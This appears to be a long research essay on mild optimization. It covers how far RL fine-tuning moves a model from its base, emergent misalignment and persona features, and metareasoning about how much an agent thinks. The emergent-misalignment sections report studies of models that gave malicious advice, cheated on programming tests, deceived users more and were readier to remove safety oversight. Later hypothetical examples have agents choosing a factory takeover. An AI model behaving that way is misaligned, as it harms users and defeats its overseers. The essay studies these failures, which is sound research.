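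Zhang and colleagues did a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. On 120 AIME problems, taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The gain seems to depend on having the right words in the right places. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait".

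These experiments do show a model searching harder in a limited sense. With the borrowed tokens, the average solution grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, and in one example the model checked for double-counting before answering. The extra effort all went into a maths problem that the user had set. Neither experiment tested whether the model would pursue goals of its own.

A model can differ from its base model by many bits even if only a few tokens change. If the base model gave each of 38 borrowed tokens a probability of 25%, always choosing them would add up to a difference of 76 bits. In principle, raising the chance of solving a problem from 8% to 25% needs only about 0.19 bits. *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't show how far the models moved because it never exceeds 1 bit per token, even if the trained model always writes something that the base model never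 would.

A change can look even smaller when measured by the number of parameters trained. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, which altered the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along fixed directions. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the improvement from training all its parameters, which raised the score to 55.2.

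The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the training process was much like the optimizer that can output only n bits. 208 bits can't contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and had to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This seems right, although their starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones, so a tiny change may bring out more in future models. A change that takes up only a few bytes could still cause a large KL divergence, because changing one number enough can turn a model's output into nonsense.

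### When training goes beyond the base model

Later work disputes the idea that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell and hid the new successes. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), an experiment with a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising.

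A smaller study found that training mostly helped a model select answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Yet when the researchers continued another training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they attribute to better reasoning.

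These findings are easier to reconcile if training can reward only the attempts it samples. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model learns a new action once enough groups of attempts have included a success with it. If a solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model makes eight attempts per problem, about one group in 125 contains it. A short run may barely reward that solution, while a long run can make it common. The model may then begin to find solutions it could not reach before. Many small selections could therefore move the model far from the base model, even if each step reinforces only what the current model can already do.

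How much this happens probably depends on the task. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training sharpens skills a model already has, but may produce new ones on tasks just beyond its current ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports training runs that mostly sharpened existing behaviour, but warns that they did not test longer training on more varied tasks.

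### A narrow lesson that changes character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented insecure code as educational. The effect seems to have come from the kind of character who would write such code without saying so, rather than from the code itself.

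In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too caused broad misalignment, and the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they inferred that the misaligned character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

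They looked for that character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring components called features. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after training GPT-4o on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a much smaller share than it took for misalignment to appear in the model's answers.

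Other studies support the idea that the character exists before narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes directions in a model's internal activity that were found before any misaligned version was trained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

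A developer can't easily keep such characters out of a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in four models' pretraining data, and all four became misaligned after narrow training, including one pretrained on extra examples of well-behaved AI. But persona features are probably not the whole explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% and stronger features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, but most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

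### How small is the change of character?

Training very few parameters can be enough to make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner and others that caused emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to the matrix, so a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix needs only 10,000 trained numbers instead of 25 million. In this line of work, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) similarly reports that the change involves very few internal directions, however large the adapter.

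The size of a change in behaviour, measured in bits, depends on how likely the behaviour was before. Suppose an assistant gives a malicious answer to a question one time in 2²⁰. Raising this to 40% takes at least 0.4 × 20 − 0.97, or about 7 bits per answer. If a base model continuing the same text gave such an answer one time in 32, the same rise to 40% would take only about 1 bit. A developer's training makes malicious answers rarer, so a misaligned assistant could even be closer to the base model than a well-behaved one is. Both figures are minimums, because training also changes style and vocabulary.

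A direct test is to penalize KL divergence during the narrow training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Soligo and others in which such a penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. The penalty also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from their usual behaviour. The suppression suggests that the change of character usually involves a noticeable divergence. It doesn't rule out a change of character with little divergence from the original model, because the penalty could have kept training from reaching one that exists.

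The effect's stability is also in some doubt. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which suggests that the change was shallow. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They concluded that the effect is real but brittle, and that minor properties of the data can strongly influence it.

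### Stronger and differently motivated at once

A model that answers like a villain is not necessarily good at planning. Wang and colleagues tested character by grading a model's answers to 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A model can score badly on this test by recommending fraud, even if it is unable to commit it. Their toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character, which is a change of motive or manner rather than of search. The maths experiments, by contrast, measure problem-solving and not the model's goals.

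The nearest case to a combined change is a version of o3-mini, studied by Wang and colleagues, that learned to cheat. It was trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a grader that overlooked changes to the tests, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. It showed no misalignment on the 44 questions, but it deceived users more often than a version trained on the same tasks with a strict grader, and was more willing to remove safety oversight when this helped it reach an objective. Pursuing a flawed score had changed its behaviour in other settings. However, the comparison doesn't show that it searched harder than the strictly graded version, and the study did not test how small a divergence could produce the change.

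None of these experiments shows a model both searching more and changing character while its measured KL divergence from the base model stays small. A developer with access to both models could test for this, but would have to measure the total KL divergence over whole conversations and how well each model plans towards a goal that nobody gave it. Measuring such planning is much harder than grading maths answers or opinions about ruling the world.

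## How does an agent decide which computations are worth doing?

An agent that thinks before it acts has to decide what to think about and when to stop. Programmers often make this decision in advance by setting a search depth or a time limit. In rational metareasoning, the agent makes it. The agent treats each computation as an action and weighs how much it would improve the decision against the resources it uses, usually time. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea for chess programs in 1968, and two groups developed it in the late 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied it to urgent medical decisions, and *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald) applied it to the board game Othello. The theory matters for mild optimization because it predicts how hard an agent will think, given how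 it chooses among its options.

### What one more computation is worth

In the medical example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program recommends the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which depends on how good or bad each outcome would be.

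The program needs time to calculate this probability. It starts with wide upper and lower bounds and halves the gap between them about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.5 and 0.75. Both bounds are above the threshold, so an exact figure couldn't change the recommendation, and more computation would only delay treatment. In tests with a network of 37 medical variables, Horvitz and colleagues found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete.

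The value of a computation, in a form equivalent to the one that De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give, is

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

Here c is the computation, and b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after it. V(b) is the expected utility of the agent's best available action given beliefs b. The agent doesn't know the result of the computation in advance, so E averages V(b′) over the possible results. The cost is in the same units as utility. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

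Suppose option A is worth 0.5. Option B is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and one computation would reveal its worth. An agent that doesn't compute expects 0.5 from either option. If it does compute, half the time it finds that B is worse and takes A for 0.5. The other half of the time it takes B, which is then worth 0.75 on average. The agent therefore expects ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.75 = 0.625. The gain is 0.125, so it should compute if the resources this uses are worth less than that.

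In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013, first presented in 1990), Russell writes this gain as the integral of p(x) · (x − α) over all x above α, where α is the value of the current best option and p(x) is the probability density of the other option's value after the computation. With α = 0.5 and p(x) = 1 between 0 and 1, the integral is again 0.125.

### Higher stakes and longer thought

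If every value in the example were 1,000 times larger and the penalty for computing stayed the same, the computation would gain 125. Almost any amount of thought would then be worthwhile.

Even when an agent may need many computations because each gives only partial evidence, the expected number has an upper limit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that, under the best policy, this number is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Otherwise the agent would expect to lose more by computing than it could gain from knowing everything. If each computation in the example gave only a noisy hint about B and cost 0.001, the limit would be 125 computations. With stakes 1,000 times higher, it would be 125,000.

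An agent may stop long before it reaches this limit. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes reasoning with diminishing returns, where the benefit after time t is 1 − e^(−kt). The agent should stop when the benefit of thinking a moment longer equals the value lost to the delay. If k is 1 per minute and each minute of delay loses 0.1, it should stop after ln(10), or about 2.3 minutes. If the benefits are 1,000 times larger and the loss per minute is the same, it should stop after ln(10,000), or about 9.2 minutes, which is only four times as long.

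An agent that drafts plans at random and keeps the best one responds far more strongly to the stakes. Suppose the plans' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each draft subtracts 0.01 from the net value. The agent should then write about 40 drafts, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula for the best of n draws. If the values are 1,000 times larger, it should write about 23,000, which raises the selection from about 5 bits to more than 14. If one draft in 100,000 fools the evaluator completely, the chance of drafting such a plan rises from 0.04% to about 21%.

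### What a mild choice does to the motive to think

The formula assumes that the agent will take the best option it knows of. Suppose instead that it takes the better of the two options with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 would do this if its base distribution gave each option a probability of 1/2. After the computation, the better option is worth 0.625 on average and the worse one 0.375, so the agent expects 0.75 · 0.625 + 0.25 · 0.375 = 0.5625. Its gain from computing is 0.0625, half the maximizer's. An agent that picks at random expects 0.5 whether it computes or not, so it has no reason to do any computation.

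In this example, an agent that takes the better option with probability p gains 2p − 1 times as much from computing as a maximizer does. The last two columns of the table apply Horvitz's diminishing returns, assuming that mildness reduces the benefit of computing in the same proportion.

| Chance of taking the better option | Gain from the computation | Thinking time, original stakes | Thinking time, stakes 1,000 times higher |
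|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximizer) | 0.125 | 2.3 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 1.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 0.55 | 0.0125 | none | 6.9 minutes |
| 0.5 (random pick) | 0 | none | none |

Mild choice weakens an agent's motive to think, but when the stakes are high, even an agent that chooses almost at random thinks for three quarters as long as a maximizer. Similarly, if mildness halved what the agent that drafts plans gains from each draft, it would still write about 12,000 drafts at the higher stakes.

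The effect also depends on the agent valuing its computations by the mild rule. A designer could easily keep the standard formula, with its maximum inside V, and make only the final choice mild. That agent would value the computation at 0.125 but gain only 0.0625 from it. If running the computation lowered value by 0.1, the agent would still run it and lose 0.0375 on average. It would search exactly as much as a maximizer, despite its mild final choice. If it could redesign itself, it would have a reason to remove the mismatch, and it could do this by choosing less mildly instead of thinking less.

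The example has only two options, and its computation reveals everything, so it illustrates the effect without showing how large it would be in a real agent. Thinking less isn't always safer. Half the time, the computation reveals that B is worse than it seemed, and an agent with little motive to think also has little motive to check its plans for hidden harm.

### Planning a train of thought

A computation may be useless by itself but lead to a useful one. To account for this, Hay and colleagues treat the whole train of thought as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Kosoy used for quantilal control. In this metalevel version, the actions are computations and they change the agent's beliefs instead of the outside world. In 2018 Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, wrote it with four components:

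- B is the set of belief states the agent can be in.
- A is the set of computations, plus one further action, ⊥, which means "stop thinking and act".
- T(b, c, b′) is the probability that computation c changes belief state b into b′.
- r(b, c) is the reward. It is −cost(c) for a computation, and V(b) for stopping.

The best policy maximizes the expected total reward, which is the value of the final decision minus the penalty for the computation used to reach it. A designer could make this agent mild by replacing V(b) with the expected value of a mild choice. The agent would then have less to gain from thinking, but it would still look for the sequence of computations with the highest expected total reward.

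Penalizing an agent for each computation doesn't guarantee that it will stop by any fixed time. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. It can simulate the second option, with a small penalty for each simulation. If the penalty is low enough, the agent should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Each pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the agent where it started. (The paper gives this chance as 1 in 3.) The probability that it is still undecided after 20 simulations is about 1 in 3,300, so very long deliberations are possible but rare.

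### Looking one computation ahead

Finding the best policy for choosing computations is usually too hard, so programs often value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption and say it is untenable in general.

A tornado warning example, with numbers from Callaway and colleagues, shows how looking only one computation ahead can fail. An emergency manager starts with a 10% probability that a city will suffer serious damage. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate before serious damage costs 20. The expected cost of staying is therefore 2, so the manager should evacuate. A simulation that predicts no serious damage would lower the probability to 5% and the expected cost of staying to 1, the same as evacuating. One simulation therefore can't improve the decision, so a manager who looked only one computation ahead would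 never run any. Two simulations that both predict no serious damage would lower the expected cost of staying to 0.67. The chance of getting both is 85.5%, so being willing to run two saves 0.285 on average.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent using the shortcut chooses to compute, the best policy would also compute. The agent can therefore stop computing too soon, but never too late. This makes it somewhat mild by accident, but a better method of choosing computations would remove that mildness. The mildness fails the standard Taylor and colleagues set because it depends on the agent's lack of ability.

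Despite its flaws, the shortcut can make a search much more efficient. Russell tested an Othello program that repeatedly carried out the computation with the highest net value and moved when none was worth doing. Its opponent searched six moves deep using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines that can't affect its choice. The new program won six of eight games while examining 76,371 positions to the opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but it needed far less search to play about as well.

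It is difficult to make an agent mild by limiting its computation, because an agent that chooses its computations well can search effectively within a small limit. Callaway and colleagues note that the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second to beat Garry Kasparov, who played almost as well while examining about three per second.

### Learning which computations to choose

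Callaway and colleagues developed a method for learning a good policy for choosing computations from experience. They assume that the benefit of an ideal train of thought lies between the benefit of one computation followed by a decision and the benefit of perfect information. Their program estimates the value of a computation by taking a weighted average of these two benefits and a third, the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the option the computation is about, and then subtracting a multiple of the penalty for doing the computation. During training, the program adjusts the weights to maximize the value of its final decisions minus the total penalty for its computations.

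In the simplest test, an agent had to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. It gained 1 point if right and lost 1 if wrong. It could look at up to 29 pieces of evidence first, but each one lowered its score. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the best possible result for every size of deduction tested. In cases where the best policy used more than one piece of evidence, the learned policy did 20% better on average than looking one computation ahead.

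In another test, the agent could simulate between two and five gambles before choosing one. In the hardest test, it planned a route through a branching tree and could accept a penalty to reveal whether each stop was worth 1 or −1. The table shows the average reward minus the penalty for thinking. For the planning test, this result is divided by the height of the tree.

| Policy | Choosing a gamble | Planning a route |
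|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | not calculated for large trees |
| Learned policy | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Looking one computation ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always thinking as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Thinking as long as possible was by far the worst policy, because the agent incurred penalties for many computations that didn't improve its decision. An agent can therefore have a good reason to think less even if it maximizes everything. But this reason depends entirely on the penalty for computing. In the tests with gambles, unlimited deliberation did badly on average but was competitive when the penalty per simulation was 0.0003 or less.

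For the tornado problem, Callaway and colleagues gave the manager 24 hours and one supercomputer to simulate the effects on 10 or 30 cities. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy led to better evacuations than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, so the time spent choosing was negligible here. But choosing computations is itself a computation, and this regress led Russell and Subramanian (1995) to study bounded optimality, which judges an agent's whole program. In practice, the method is limited because it assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work, and because the time needed to calculate the exact benefit of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

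### Language models that choose how long to reason

A language model's written reasoning has an obvious cost, the number of tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to maximize

R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ · l(z)

In this formula, x is a question, y is its correct answer and z is the model's written reasoning. P is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the reasoning. l(z) is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. The model generated four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards.

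De Sabbata and colleagues compared the new method with STaR, which trains a model on any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The new method shortened the reasoning by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.4% to 50.1% for the smaller model and from 61.9% to 63.5% for the larger one. The smaller model also learned to adjust its effort, writing an average of 72 tokens for questions that the original model could answer without reasoning and 145 for the others. The version that its developer had trained to follow instructions wrote about 220 tokens for both kinds. They did not test agents in complex digital environments, where an agent would also have to account for its use of tools and other resources.

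Later papers report larger reductions in computation. In *Meta-R1* (2025), a reasoning model with added control over its own thinking used only 15.7% to 32.7% as many tokens as the ordinary model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes two errors in the older theory's terms: a model overthinks if it continues when more reasoning is no longer worth the computation it takes, and underthinks if it stops when more reasoning would still be worth it.

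### Good enough, or the most reward net of cost?

De Sabbata and colleagues use a reward that trains a model to maximize the benefit of its reasoning minus a penalty for each token. The reward has no threshold at which an answer becomes good enough, so the model is still maximizing, though it can look like satisficing. Once the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, further reasoning can raise the logarithm of that probability by at most 0.105. At the penalty used in the experiments, γ = 0.1 per token, that gain justifies only about one more token, so the model should stop. If the penalty were 1,000 times smaller, the same gain could justify about 1,000 tokens. The agent that painted cars had a similar reason to keep going from 0.999 to 0.9999.

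To stop at good enough, a model would need a different rule. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translates psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking into algorithms. In one, a learner sets a target level of mastery and raises it by, say, a tenth to allow for forgetting, so a target of 80% becomes 88%. A fixed target like this doesn't rise just because thinking takes fewer resources. But as with satisficers generally, a demanding target can require an enormous amount of thought, and the rule doesn't limit what the agent thinks about while trying to reach it. Oh and Gobet have not tested their proposal.

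Current models don't seem to follow either rule when they have several tasks. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions. Each question showed its point value, and all questions on an exam shared one token budget. A model that maximized its total score would put in more effort where the points justified it. Yet the correlation between effort and points was only 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths.

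The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens. On 20-question exams, five of the models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a generous budget for that question alone. Telling the models to plan their budget made most of them spread their effort over more questions, but they still took little account of how many points each question was worth.

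These models don't think harder when more is at stake. A designer of mild agents might welcome this, but it is a lack of skill that lowers the models' scores, so developers have good reason to train it away. Fan and colleagues mention one such attempt, in which researchers trained models to decide which problems to solve and which to skip under a shared limit.

Better control over reasoning can also lead a model to reason more. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent explicitly decides which work is worth doing next. With three leading models and four benchmarks, it beat agents without this step in every comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving at budgets where the others levelled off. It also used more of its budget than they did. An agent that is penalized for each token has a reason to stop early, but one with a fixed budget and no reward for saving any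 of it should keep thinking as long as another computation might help.

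## Does deciding how to decide ever end?

An agent that weighs its computations before carrying them out has to think to do so, and something has to determine how it does that thinking. In an example from Lipman (1991), *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, a person can have either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They can see the number, so they have all the information they need, but they don't know whether it is prime. They could guess, or test the number on a calculator. If they don't know whether the calculator can handle the test, they could first buy a book of algorithms, but then they have to decide whether the book is worth buying, and so on.

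Actions are level 0 of this regress. Ways of choosing an action are level 1, ways of choosing among those are level 2, and so on. In practice the regress ends, because any program that produces an answer stops at some level. For mild optimization, it matters which level that is and how much selection happens there.

### A mild rule with a maximizer above it

A satisficer needs a threshold, an order in which to consider its options, and a rule for adjusting the threshold. Thorstad (2022) points out in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that higher-level deliberation can choose all of these, and often does. In the car-painting example, three plans pass a threshold of 0.95. A maximizing rule at level 2 could leave the threshold unchanged but have the satisficer consider the factory takeover first, and the satisficer would accept it.

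The same can happen to a quantilizer. A level-2 rule that chose q to maximize the average score would set it to 0.001 or less, and the quantilizer would then always take over the factories. If the designer fixed the base distribution and a minimum q of 0.1, and no higher level could alter either, the chance of a takeover would stay at 1%.

Maximizing at a higher level can also favour mildness, depending on what the agent maximizes. In the three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a designer who could measure true quality would choose the quantilizer over the maximizer. But on the flawed score, the maximizer gets 0.64 and the quantilizer gets 0.62, so an agent that used this score to choose its own decision rule would choose to maximize.

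### Following the regress past infinity

Lipman asks whether a single model of an agent could contain every level of deciding how to decide. The model lists the agent's options and the possible states of the world, which represent everything the agent is unsure about. Each computation answers a question about those states, and computations can be combined into decision procedures, such as "test the number, then take the $100 if it is prime and the prize if it isn't". Adding these procedures to the options creates new uncertainty, for example about how long the test takes, which makes further computations possible. Lipman looks for a fixed point, where another round would add nothing. At that point the model already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty and all the agent's uncertainty about those ways.

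Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on usually don't reach a fixed point, even if they continue forever. Once all of them are in place, the agent could follow a procedure of asking a question about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains that procedure. Lipman therefore adds another level after all the finite ones and continues from there, creating a transfinite sequence.

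He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. Each procedure can involve only a limited number of questions. If the sequence is long enough, all of those questions concern levels below some point in it, and the next level already contains the procedure. The finite levels together are enough under stricter assumptions, namely that procedures have a maximum number of steps and that each computation has finitely many possible results and uses information from at most a fixed number of levels.

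The general proof also needs a limit on how much one computation can reveal. Without that limit, there would be a computation for every possible set of states. Any collection has more subsets than members, so there would always be more options than states, too many for the states to describe the agent's uncertainty about them. Lipman further assumes that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the existing ones. The proof shows that a suitable model exists but not how to construct it, and the agent doesn't have to think through the levels.

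Lipman completes the model by assuming that the agent chooses the option it perceives as best. He argues that nothing could explain why someone would see one option as best but choose another. This is a weak form of optimality, because the agent's perception may be badly wrong. No procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself.

The regress could stop at a mild choice instead of an optimal one, since Lipman's theorems describe the agent's options and uncertainty and don't depend on how it chooses. His argument for choosing the best option is reasonable for predicting people, but a machine may choose another option because its program picks at random from the top tenth.

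The complete list of options would include procedures such as "search for a year and take the highest-scoring plan", which a satisficer might accept. A quantilizer would limit this risk if it had a trusted base distribution over whole procedures, including the thinking. If people followed such a procedure one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would follow it at most 1% of the time. This would make the agent's reasoning mild as well as its actions. However, such a distribution would be even harder to obtain than one over actions, because recordings of people show what they did but little about how they decided.

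### When a sensible method leads to a worse choice

Thorstad doubts that models like Lipman's describe the problems real agents face. Each further level takes much more thought to solve, and the benefits soon diminish. He considers the regress together with a second paradox, in which a rational way of deciding leads to an action that looks irrational.

In his example, a traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and then book a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range.

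One response is that an action is rational if it results from a rational procedure. Thorstad objects that this excuses too much. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It may be reasonable not to check every quick answer, but this one is still wrong, because the ball costs 5 cents.

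A mild agent is in a similar position to the traveller. It may choose to spray the car in a garage, which scores 0.97, even though taking over the factories scores 0.9999. Thorstad thinks the traveller would probably change her mind if someone showed her the better room. An agent that reviewed its choices by their scores would likewise switch to taking over the factories, but one that checked only whether it had followed its procedure would find nothing to correct. Thorstad rejects this procedural check as an account of human rationality, but it may be the safer design for a mild machine.

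Thorstad also discusses the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to stop deliberating at some level and settle for a satisfactory action. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result, and that choosing a threshold restarts the regress. This is a good objection to the claim that stopping there is rational. It matters less to an engineer, who can set the threshold and prevent the agent from revisiting it.

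A less demanding condition lets an agent stop deliberating once no further round is clearly better than acting, so an agent in doubt would act. This condition may not keep the agent's reasoning mild when thinking takes few resources and the stakes are high, because another round could remain clearly better for a very long time.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by a maximizing standard. Satisficing is the right way to choose a hotel room if no other way of choosing has a higher expected utility after accounting for effort, but the room chosen is right only if no other room is better. On many views, people face only the first few levels, because they can't act on considerations beyond those. At the twelfth level, it may be best not to deliberate at all. People may handle level 2 mostly through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, without reasoning about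 their own reasoning.

Here the regress ends where the agent's abilities end, so its endpoint is not a dependable limit on an AI. A more capable agent would face more levels and have to meet the maximizing standard at each. Thorstad's standard does not require an agent to calculate the best option, so a mild procedure can satisfy it. But if the agent judges procedures by a flawed score, a mild one passes only while the resources needed for a harder search outweigh the improvement in score. It may stop passing as computation gets cheaper.

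### Letting the designer do the optimizing

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by optimizing the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if it satisfies

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run

V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments, including any loss from thinking too long. The utility function defines the designer's problem, and the program doesn't have to contain it. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can run only a finite number of different chess programs, so at least one must achieve the best average result under tournament rules, and it may do so without ever considering whether to think longer.

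In a small worked example, an agent has three procedures, and a deadline arrives at a random time within ten seconds. The procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the deadline arrives, the agent uses the best answer it has completed. Running the first procedure and then the second gives an average value of 0.25, while running only the third gives 0.21. The designer can calculate this in advance and give the agent a fixed list to follow. In a simulated mail sorter built this way, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure when around six letters arrived per minute.

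The program can even be a satisficer. Russell and Subramanian describe one that runs the best available procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. It stops when an answer reaches a given level of quality. They prove that for sufficiently complex tasks where the value of time is known, this program does at least as well as any other if its computer is faster by a constant factor. But the required quality is what the best program would reach before acting, so someone has to maximize, by working out the best solution, before the satisficer can run.

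Bounded optimality moves the optimization to the designer, or to a learning algorithm that does the designer's search. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so choosing one particular program of that size would take 67 million bits of selection. The true figure would be lower, since many programs behave identically, but it could still be far above the 20 bits that separate a one-in-a-million plan from ordinary behaviour. If the utility function is flawed, this selection favours programs that exploit the flaw, even if the chosen program does no searching when it runs.

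A designer can be mild by testing only a few ordinary programs, stopping training early or quantilizing over programs. If the designer maximizes instead, only the machine limits how hard the chosen program searches. The best program for a fast computer may well be one that plans as hard as it can, and a faster computer would allow a stronger program.

### A formula for dividing the time

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, let the agent decide how much to plan its own reasoning, but keep this decision very simple. They divide its total time into three parts:

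t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

The agent spends t_e solving the problem, t_m planning how to solve it, and t_mm deciding how to divide its time between the two. t_mm is assumed to be a small constant, because this decision only requires putting a few numbers into a formula.

The analysis starts with an agent that can't plan its reasoning and only has to decide when to stop. Reasoning has the same diminishing returns as in Horvitz, with k setting the speed of the work, and each second reduces the net value by c. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Using the formula takes 0.01 seconds and lowers the value by only 0.0004, so the agent would gain little by considering whether to use it.

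Planning can make the work faster. Suppose each second of planning adds 0.1 to k. The best division is then about 4.0 seconds of planning and 5.0 seconds of work, which raises the net value to about 0.56. The agent thinks for slightly less time in total but gets more than twice the value.

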